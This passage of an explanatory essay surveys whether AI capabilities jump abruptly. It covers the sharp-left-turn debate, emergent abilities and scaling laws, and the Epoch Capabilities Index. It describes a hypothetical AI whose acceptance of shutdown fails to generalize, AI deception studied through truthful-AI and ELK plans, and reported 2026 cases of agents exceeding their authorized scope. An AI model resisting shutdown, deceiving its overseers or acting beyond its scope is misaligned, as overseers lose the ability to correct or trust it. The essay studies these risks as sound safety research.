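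Ngo examined Christiano's objection in two parts. He gave about 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. One reason for doubt is that experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest the usefulness of culture rises steeply with copying accuracy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*, the first mistake comes on average at copy number 1/(1 − *q*). That is the 10th copy at 90% accuracy, the 20th at 95% and the 100th at 99%. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could therefore have made culture take off abruptly, even if selection had favoured culture all along.

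He gave only a 30% chance to the other part, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Researchers have overlooked such improvements before, as when the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Minsky and Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. An oversight may also matter more the longer it lasts, because an idea that would have caused a modest jump on one decade's computers could cause a much larger one on the next decade's.

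### A large change in power

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the leap by something that AI training doesn't share. An animal learns throughout its life, and when it dies nearly everything it has learned is lost. Only its genes reach the next generation. Human culture preserves part of the learning as well. Quintin Pope estimates how much difference this makes:

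1. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation. Evolution makes one.
2. Suppose that only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture.
3. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The calculation treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. This is hard to check, although Pope thinks the brain's adjustments are probably better. Even if he is wrong by a factor of 100, culture is still about a thousand times faster.

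On this account, individual brains improved smoothly and the leap came when a blockage cleared. AI developers don't face that blockage, because they don't use billions of times more computing power on short-lived learners than on the process that selects among them. Pope's closest example is an experimental method in which one learning process trains another. The inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process. Pope therefore considers evolution a poor guide to AI development.

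AI Impacts' method would count every year of human culture as a large discontinuity until somebody chose a new baseline, because on Pope's figures each year is worth about 100,000 years of the earlier kind of progress. It therefore makes more sense to call the human case a trend break. Soares's own examples of what humans changed are airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. People made most of those gains in the last few centuries, but humans already had roughly their present brains 100,000 years ago, when they were making stone tools.

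Culture may not be the whole explanation. General reasoning and the capacity for culture seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if only culture mattered. Pope also allows that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, if AI systems came to do most AI research or gathered their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study in advance, since developers can already experiment with weak versions of both.

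### Drives that came apart from their purpose

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading its genes, including the copies carried by relatives. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not produce creatures that care only about fitness. Such creatures would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their fitness. Soares answers that apes could not reason about fitness at all, so selection gave them hunger and sexual pleasure, which led to offspring in their environment. When humans later became able to understand fitness, they kept pursuing these pleasures rather than adopting fitness as a goal, and invented condoms to have sex without conceiving.

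Some writers deny that anything went wrong. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, summarizes their arguments. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that humans have not gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may one day settle other planets. Kaj Sotala adds that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and was never a target, and that our evolved drives still work, since people still enjoy sugar and sex. Byrnes replies that people who wanted fitness for its own sake would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

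Pope's objection is more damaging. Each generation learns afresh in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans resemble two separately trained systems. Comparing them can't show what happens when developers train one system and then use it somewhere new. The objection is strong for models that stop learning before release, but weaker for those that keep learning during use, because their later behaviour would depend on experiences their developers had not chosen.

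Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", again compares training to natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares it to selective breeding. Developers who use gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, decide what text the model sees, much as a breeder controls an animal's surroundings. A reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* also suspected that the comparison with evolution obscures more than it reveals.

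Breeding gives more grounds for hope, because breeders have produced many docile animals. But they have never had to control an animal more intelligent than themselves, the situation the book is about. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed to another difference from evolution. Language models learn from millions of anecdotes, court judgments and works of philosophy, which describe what people value in far more detail than a few crude drives could.

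### Why alignment would fail to generalize

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English, to leave a game when certain characters tell it to, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI's abilities then begin to generalize, the training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad outcomes were unlikely keeps working, but the training that made it accept shutdown fails.

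He explains the difference by arguing that many tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, just as many problems about sharing apples teach the same arithmetic. But those lessons can serve almost any goal, and nothing pulls the system equally strongly towards the goal its developers prefer. Accepting shutdown is also at odds with most goals, since a system that is switched off can't achieve them. Yudkowsky makes the related point that training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to false predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every test.

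*Sharp Left Turn*, a reader's review of Soares's post, sketches how this might happen inside a network. Early in training, the network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goal. Training then favours a more unified arrangement that pursues goals more effectively. Many such arrangements, each with a different goal, could score equally well, so training may not preserve the original goal. This is a conjecture, and the reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well. The change would also occur during training, when developers could still intervene.

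None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Soares notes that humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

### Two research plans that assume the problem away

In a follow-up post, Soares argued that most alignment research avoids the problem of the sharp left turn or assumes it won't happen. He replied to imagined versions of other researchers and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them.

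One plan, which Soares associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they are planning to deceive anyone. Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Such a system might make diamond-like things throughout training and then pursue something else, much as humans evolved to reproduce but came to use birth control. Truth is harder to specify than diamond because it depends on what the operators understand and on which simplifications count as manipulation. The plan would need a reason to expect truthfulness to survive the turn when other trained properties don't, and Soares had not seen one.

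The other plan, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), trains a second system to report what the first one knows, including when it starts to consider deception. Developers could then train the bad behaviour away. Soares sees two problems. The first system's new abilities might come from outside training, much as human knowledge accumulated in books rather than genes, leaving developers no training step to correct. The second system might also stop understanding the first. He compares this to a researcher who scans the brains of a line of mammals as they evolve, and has decoded their vision quite well when the animals suddenly invent a language and start thinking about topology. If the second system becomes capable enough to keep up, somebody has to keep it honest, which is the same difficulty that truthful AI faces.

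Both criticisms depend on the turn being sharp. If most new abilities come from training in small steps, developers can update the second system after each step, and ELK looks much more promising. Soares recognizes this, and says the plan assumes that capability comes slowly, through gradient descent. He supports efforts to understand the inner workings of models, but doubts they will succeed on the scale required.

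### The opposite claim

Beren Millidge thinks Soares has the comparison backwards. His *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about. A reward model, which scores a system's outputs during training, is often a small addition to a far larger model. Byrnes gives the example of a terrible plague, which he doesn't know how to make but knows he is against. If training can give an AI preferences at all, they might likewise cover actions it can't yet take.

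The reward model's small size is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward model relies on the large model underneath. A system can also know what people want without wanting it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps competent behaviour generalise more than it helps aligned behaviour. On this view, the main problem isn't that an AI will misunderstand its supervisors.

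Pope has a more practical argument. He compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the advances include better ways of dividing computing power between model size and training data. He expects none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques, although the people behind the advances made no effort to preserve them. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new design could break. However, all eleven advances were fairly modest, and Soares's argument concerns a much larger one.

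### How much an AI learns by itself

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree because they are imagining different amounts of human supervision. Science needs people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes thinks Pope considered only the passing on of ideas, which language models already do well. The models available in early 2025 still depended largely on people to select good ideas and store them permanently, although Byrnes warned that this might soon change.

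As long as people do the selecting, they can respond to each discovery and say what they want done with it. Alignment may then extend further than capability, as Millidge and Pope expect. An AI that did all of this by itself would keep creating options that its developers had never considered and its training had not covered.

To avoid the usual objections to comparing AI development with evolution, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them sensible drives, tests them in Africa, and leaves for 5,000 generations. When she returns in 2025, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Whether she is pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, but she is certainly surprised. Byrnes expects AI developers to be surprised in the same way.

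Developers would presumably check on their systems more often than Ev did. Byrnes agrees that this makes a big difference, but he thinks people will eventually build AI that works without constant approval, because an AI chief executive would be useless if it couldn't work out new things in new fields. He is mostly pessimistic about the result. He would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

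A reader objected that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes answered that autonomous learning is a separate kind of improvement, since humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains. He is right that a smooth trend in model size can't rule out such an improvement. But if it takes a couple of years, as he estimates, developers would have time to study early versions, as long as they were looking for the right thing.

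### What would tell the two sides apart

Soares and Pope make nearly the same prediction about present models. Pope expects ordinary engineering to keep alignment techniques working. Soares expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and create a false sense of security. Good scores therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Soares admitted that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models passing certain levels of capability without a turn, but he expected to recognize those levels only when he saw them, which makes his position hard to test.

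They disagree more clearly about what happens afterwards. Soares expects the methods that keep a system under control to fail at about the same time, while Pope expects limited damage that developers can repair. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world ended abruptly, whereas Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which growth would speed up well before AI was powerful enough to end the world. Byrnes expects the serious trouble only once systems can learn without supervision and without a fixed limit.

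Pope suggested testing his claim directly by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Recent models provide only indirect evidence on this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model given an extra stage of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents affected its behaviour on tests that resembled them, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on the two kinds of document scored about equally well.

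This fits Soares's suspicion that trained alignment is shallow, but OpenAI varied how far the tests were from the training material, not how capable the model was. The company also described the results as preliminary and thought other versions of the method might do better. However, training can affect behaviour far from the training examples. Researchers have found that models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, may misbehave in unrelated situations.

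Two events in 2026 give a little more evidence: the July incident with OpenAI's agents, and a September Reuters report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. These systems were very capable, so anyone who expected alignment to come without deliberate work should be less confident now. But a more capable system also gets longer tasks and more powerful tools, so it has more opportunities to misbehave. Two failures aren't enough to tell whether the cause was greater capability itself or these added opportunities. The failures also don't fit well with Soares's prediction of a false sense of security, since the problems were visible.

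### How far one case can move us

Christiano pointed out that his explanation of the human leap limits how strongly the leap supports the view that intelligence tends to jump. Let *p* be the probability that evolution had left easy gains in intelligence unused because it was selecting for other things. Even if intelligence always improves smoothly under direct selection, something like the human leap would happen with a probability of at least *p*. If intelligence tends to jump, the probability of the leap is at most 1. Seeing the leap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence tends to jump by no more than 1/*p*.

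Ngo's 50% is a reasonable value for *p*, and it means that the odds of a jump can at most double. Suppose someone started with a 10% chance that AI will jump, which is within the 3% to 14% range that the history of technology suggests. Evidence from human evolution should raise their odds from 1 to 9 to no more than 2 to 9, or about 18%. This is a real increase, but a jump is still much less likely than no jump.

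On alignment, the human case shows that selecting for one thing can produce a general intelligence that wants other things. It can't show how often this happens when someone is trying to prevent it. Nobody put early humans in situations where their drives didn't serve their fitness and then corrected the drives, but AI developers can do the equivalent with their models.

A sudden jump in human ability also wasn't necessary for the drives to fail. Sweetness stood in for nourishment, and sexual pleasure for offspring, until people learned to have one without the other through inventions that built on earlier ones. The drives didn't adapt in time because genes change far more slowly than culture. An AI that learned by itself between training runs could similarly change faster than its developers could correct it. How often they could examine and retrain it would probably matter more than whether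 its progress was smooth.

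## Emergent abilities in language models

Language models are a better test of the claim that capabilities jump than human evolution is, because researchers can train many models of different sizes and measure each one. A model's average error in predicting text falls so regularly with size that developers plan their training around it. But scores on some individual tasks have stayed at chance across several model sizes and then risen steeply.

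### A smooth curve for average error

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its average prediction error is called the loss. For a single token the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%.

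Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a power law as developers increase a model's size, its training data or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training it. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

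*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the compute (or the size, or the amount of data), *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The exponent α is often small. If it were 0.05, ten times as much compute would multiply the excess loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left, so about 45% of the original excess would remain after a ten-million-fold increase. Progress of this kind takes a lot of compute but is regular, so a developer can train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one.

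There is no settled explanation for why the scaling curve follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) treats the reason as an open question, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the slope can differ between training setups. The power law is well tested and predicts average error, but it doesn't predict whether a model can do a specific task such as addition.

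### Tasks that stayed at chance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which smooth scaling curves had poorly predicted what models could do. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

Arithmetic is the best-known example of an emergent ability given by Wei and colleagues. The test involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI had trained its 2020 model GPT-3 in several sizes, and the small versions scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the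 rise came at about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much compute. The threshold therefore differed between model families on the same task, and Wei and colleagues thought that better training data might move it too.

In another failed forecast, GPT-3's developers mistook a lack of scale for a flaw in the model's design. Given one example, the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a similar-sized model that processes text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored above chance.

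Some techniques also worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, did not beat ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different type.

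The curves used to show emergent abilities plot scores against compute, not time. All sizes of GPT-3 date from the same year, so a jump in score between two of them doesn't show a sudden advance in AI over time. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. This method gives no usable answer when the earlier scores were flat at zero, because no number of years at that rate would raise them.

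### All-or-nothing scoring

A simpler explanation is that the tests hid the progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that sharp jumps mostly come from scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

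exact-match score ≈ *p*^*L*.

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Each of the first four steps raises per-token accuracy by ten percentage points, which means one fewer wrong token on average in a ten-token answer. But the step from 50% to 60% adds only half a point to the exact-match score, while the step from 80% to 90% adds 24 points. Over the four steps, the score rises from about 0.1% to about 35%, and on a graph it seems flat at first and then rises sharply.

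Small tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.1% will get none of them right about nine times out of ten, so the graph will usually show zero even though the model has a small ability. Gaps between model sizes add to the effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and any gradual improvement between the last two would look like a single step.

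Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, so they checked the idea against GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump. When they counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each answer, the same answers improved steadily with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. As the formula predicts, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

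Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade can also jump abruptly, because on a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the right one goes from no credit to full credit. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created apparent jumps in image-processing networks that improved smoothly, by counting only images that the networks reproduced within a strict error limit.

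This is strong evidence about the arithmetic results, where the researchers could rescore the models' answers, but weaker evidence about families such as PaLM, whose answers they couldn't obtain. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching might disguise gradual gains, and had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this didn't show at what scale a score would start to rise.

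"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. An article about the paper from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

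### What a smoother score leaves in place

For many purposes, the whole answer has to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to a stranger, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. If the table described account numbers, a model with 80% accuracy per token would be useless, and one with 99% would be right nine times out of ten. The model would have become useful quite suddenly, although its accuracy per token had risen gradually. The same applies to harmful abilities, since a cyberattack that fails at one essential step usually fails completely.

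A forecast that extrapolates exact-match scores can fail even when progress is smooth, because a score of zero hides the difference between a model that can nearly do a task and one that is nowhere near. Saturated benchmarks have the same problem at the top of the scale. In principle, forecasters can easily improve exact-match forecasts by tracking per-token accuracy and converting it to an exact-match score.

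That repair doesn't work for every task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, varying the models' size and the amount of text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size. Scores improved steadily as the loss fell on eight of the sets, but on the other four (two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems) they stayed near chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

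A loss of 2.2 means the model typically assigns a probability of about 11% to the correct next token. That number doesn't seem special, and it depends on the particular training text and how that text is divided into tokens, so another developer couldn't simply adopt it as a warning level.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions with smooth metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option was still flat above the threshold and rose below it. The Brier score did improve earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at identifying the correct option. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it spreads its probability evenly over all four, the score falls to 0.75.

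In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that performance still jumped when measured with a probability-based metric, both on a test of common sense and on MMLU, the English exam benchmark that Du and colleagues had used. Changing the metric explains much, but not all, of the sharpness that people noticed in 2022.

Task scores can also depart from a smooth curve in ways other than a sudden rise. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth and predictable curve. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to read, had no trend, or broke through suddenly, so the remaining 61% is not the share of abilities that emerge abruptly.

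Lourie and colleagues also compared two experiments, with equally discouraging results for forecasters. A test of common-sense questions produced a clean curve in one experiment and a curve that changed direction in the other. Both teams had trained models on the same body of web text, but they differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually overcome such problems, as they did for neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable. For now, they advise checking that a given task has a predictable curve before relying on it.

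### Luck in the training run

Part of the sharpness comes from chance. Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Most scaling graphs show one training run at each size, because large runs cost too much to repeat.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated small training runs hundreds of times with different random seeds. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models either handled the longer sums fairly well or mostly failed, with few in between. The share of runs that succeeded rose as the models grew.

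Suppose, for example, that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average success rate over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size. In another set of runs, the first success could come one size earlier or later.

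Zhao and colleagues criticize both sides of the older dispute. They found the same two groups when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create these jumps. But the size at which a given series of runs jumped was not a fixed threshold for the ability. There was a sharp minimum at a smaller scale. At one width, for example, no model with fewer than three layers could generalize to longer sums, while some with three layers did so very well. Above the minimum, the ability became gradually more likely as scale increased.

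For larger language models, the researchers had to use a shortcut. They took two Alibaba models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values, and trained each model 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into those that scored near zero and those that scored 25% or more, while all 80 runs of the larger model scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs near zero had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. At least in this experiment, much of the jump came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which is a less dramatic ability than knowing the material.

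That account doesn't fit easily with the results of Du and colleagues, whose models improved steadily on another multiple-choice reading test well before their MMLU scores began to rise. Du and colleagues suspected that MMLU was harder. Each explanation may be right in its own setting.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the change that accompanies an emergent ability. They used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes. In one simple task, the model had to notice that a sequence was repeating and continue it. In a typical run, the probability of the right continuation stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.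 The timing of this jump varied with the seed, and in some of the smaller models it never happened. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. To test whether this change caused the jump, the researchers took the last copy of the model saved before it and gave 16 of the attention components the patterns they would have afterward. The altered copy recovered most of the missing performance. Evidently, the rest of the network had been almost ready before the jump and lacked only the change in attention.

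This is probably the clearest evidence that a language model can acquire an ability abruptly, regardless of how the ability is scored. It is uncertain whether the result applies to frontier models, because the largest model tested had 410 million parameters and the tasks were elementary. An ability such as running a cyberattack requires many skills. If a model acquires each skill at a different random time, the combined ability may develop more gradually than any single skill, or it may stay at zero until the model acquires the last essential one.

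### Forecasting the onset

Forecasters can often predict quite accurately how scores on a task will improve once they have begun to rise. While every existing model still performs at chance, it is hard to predict when the rise will begin. Snell and colleagues approached this problem by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

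Their method has four steps:

1. Take saved copies of a model from different points in its training and fine-tune each on varying numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which performance begins to rise above chance.
3. Fit a curve to show how that point shifts as the number of examples shrinks.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which an ordinary model should acquire the ability.

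The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss. On four benchmarks, the method predicted, to within 0.1, the loss at which the ability appeared. In some cases it worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, which would give a developer who quadruples training compute every year one year's warning. This is useful, but Snell and colleagues tested the method on abilities that models already had, and it needs training examples of the ability.

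Forecasts have since become more ambitious. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when a capability will emerge for each seed, with calibrated margins of error. If other researchers can reproduce this in large models, it would remove much of the uncertainty that Zhao and colleagues found. Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities as sudden, then reports that Schaeffer and colleagues contest this.

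All of these results come from models that learned by predicting text, sometimes with fine-tuning afterwards. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which often rewards only a correct final answer. Scaling laws for text prediction don't cover this stage, and the exact-match formula gives a reason to expect sharp changes in it. If a model makes 64 attempts at each problem and 0.1% of its attempts succeed, it gets a reward on only about 6% of the problems and learns very little. If 35% succeed, it gets a reward on nearly all of them. Its progress could therefore be very slow at first and then fast. Because the all-or-nothing score is part of the training, measuring the results on a smoother scale would not necessarily remove the jump. Developers can soften the effect by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier problems.

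### Safety tests on smaller models

Developers would like to test small models for dangerous abilities before they spend money on a large one. Wei, in *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, asked whether some risks might exist only in future models. Developers can already use small models to predict roughly what a large model's average error will be, but they can't yet reliably predict when it will become able to do a particular dangerous task. A small model's failure on that task is therefore weak evidence that the large one will be safe.

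The research suggests ways to make such tests more informative. Testers can give credit for partial success and run many more attempts to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. That difference matters because an attacker who tries 5,000 times would expect about five successes at that rate. Testers can also fine-tune the small model on the dangerous task before testing it, which gives some idea of what a moderately larger model will do without fine-tuning.

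Repeating the training also helps. If 30% of runs at a given size would produce a model with some ability, a single run has a 70% chance of failing to produce one, but five independent runs have only a 17% chance of all failing (0.7^5). Five full runs of a frontier model are prohibitively expensive, so testers would have to rely on smaller models, where the success rate may be much lower. Developers therefore still need to test the large model itself, both during training and at the end, since an ability can appear between two saved copies.

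None of these methods helps with an ability that nobody has thought to test. Partial credit requires a task to score, and fine-tuning requires examples of that task. Wei and colleagues noted that developers probably don't know everything a model can do from a prompt, because no one explicitly included those tasks in its training.

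## Reasoning models and laws written in training compute

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described two other ways to improve results.

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem in a long chain of written steps, and training reinforces the approaches that lead to correct answers. This suits mathematics and programming especially well, because a computer can check whether an answer is right or a program works. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which is the computation needed to run a trained model. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers uses far more than one that answers at once.

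OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8 problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 11.1. It solved 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 13.9 when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI used the same o1 model in all three tests, so the improvement from 11.1 to 13.9 came from making more attempts and choosing among them.

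More attempts helped even more in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the median for human contestants. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The gains did not extend to every task. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's answers for mathematics and coding but not for some ordinary language tasks.

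A rise from 1.8 to 11.1 problems on one exam can't show that AI capabilities jumped in general, because the exam covers a single subject in which o1 was unusually strong. Testing that claim requires a measure that covers many tasks over several years.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark saturates too soon to track progress over several years. Epoch AI borrowed its method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It relies on this formula from Epoch AI's description of the method:

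expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, the programming test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same progress can therefore look gradual on one benchmark and abrupt on another.

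Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force the index to rise smoothly over time. It sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that differences between models and changes in the rate of improvement are meaningful, but a single score by itself is not. When the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR, the length of task that a model can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, proposes using the same approach to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress.

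### A trend break in 2024

According to Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 2026, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since o1. Epoch AI fitted a separate straight line to each group, which makes it possible to measure the jump in the way AI Impacts does:

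1. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. The gap was 4.7 points.
2. At 6 points a year, 4.7 points is about 0.8 years of progress.
3. The lowest category of discontinuity starts at 10 years, or 60 points.

The conclusion holds even for the most favourable model, the full version of o1, which followed in December. It was 8.4 points above the older trend line, or 1.4 years ahead. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, is only 36 points.

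The faster rate of improvement mattered much more than the initial jump. Over the two years after o1, an extra 8 points a year adds up to 16 points, more than three times the size of the jump. This is a trend break with a small jump at the start.

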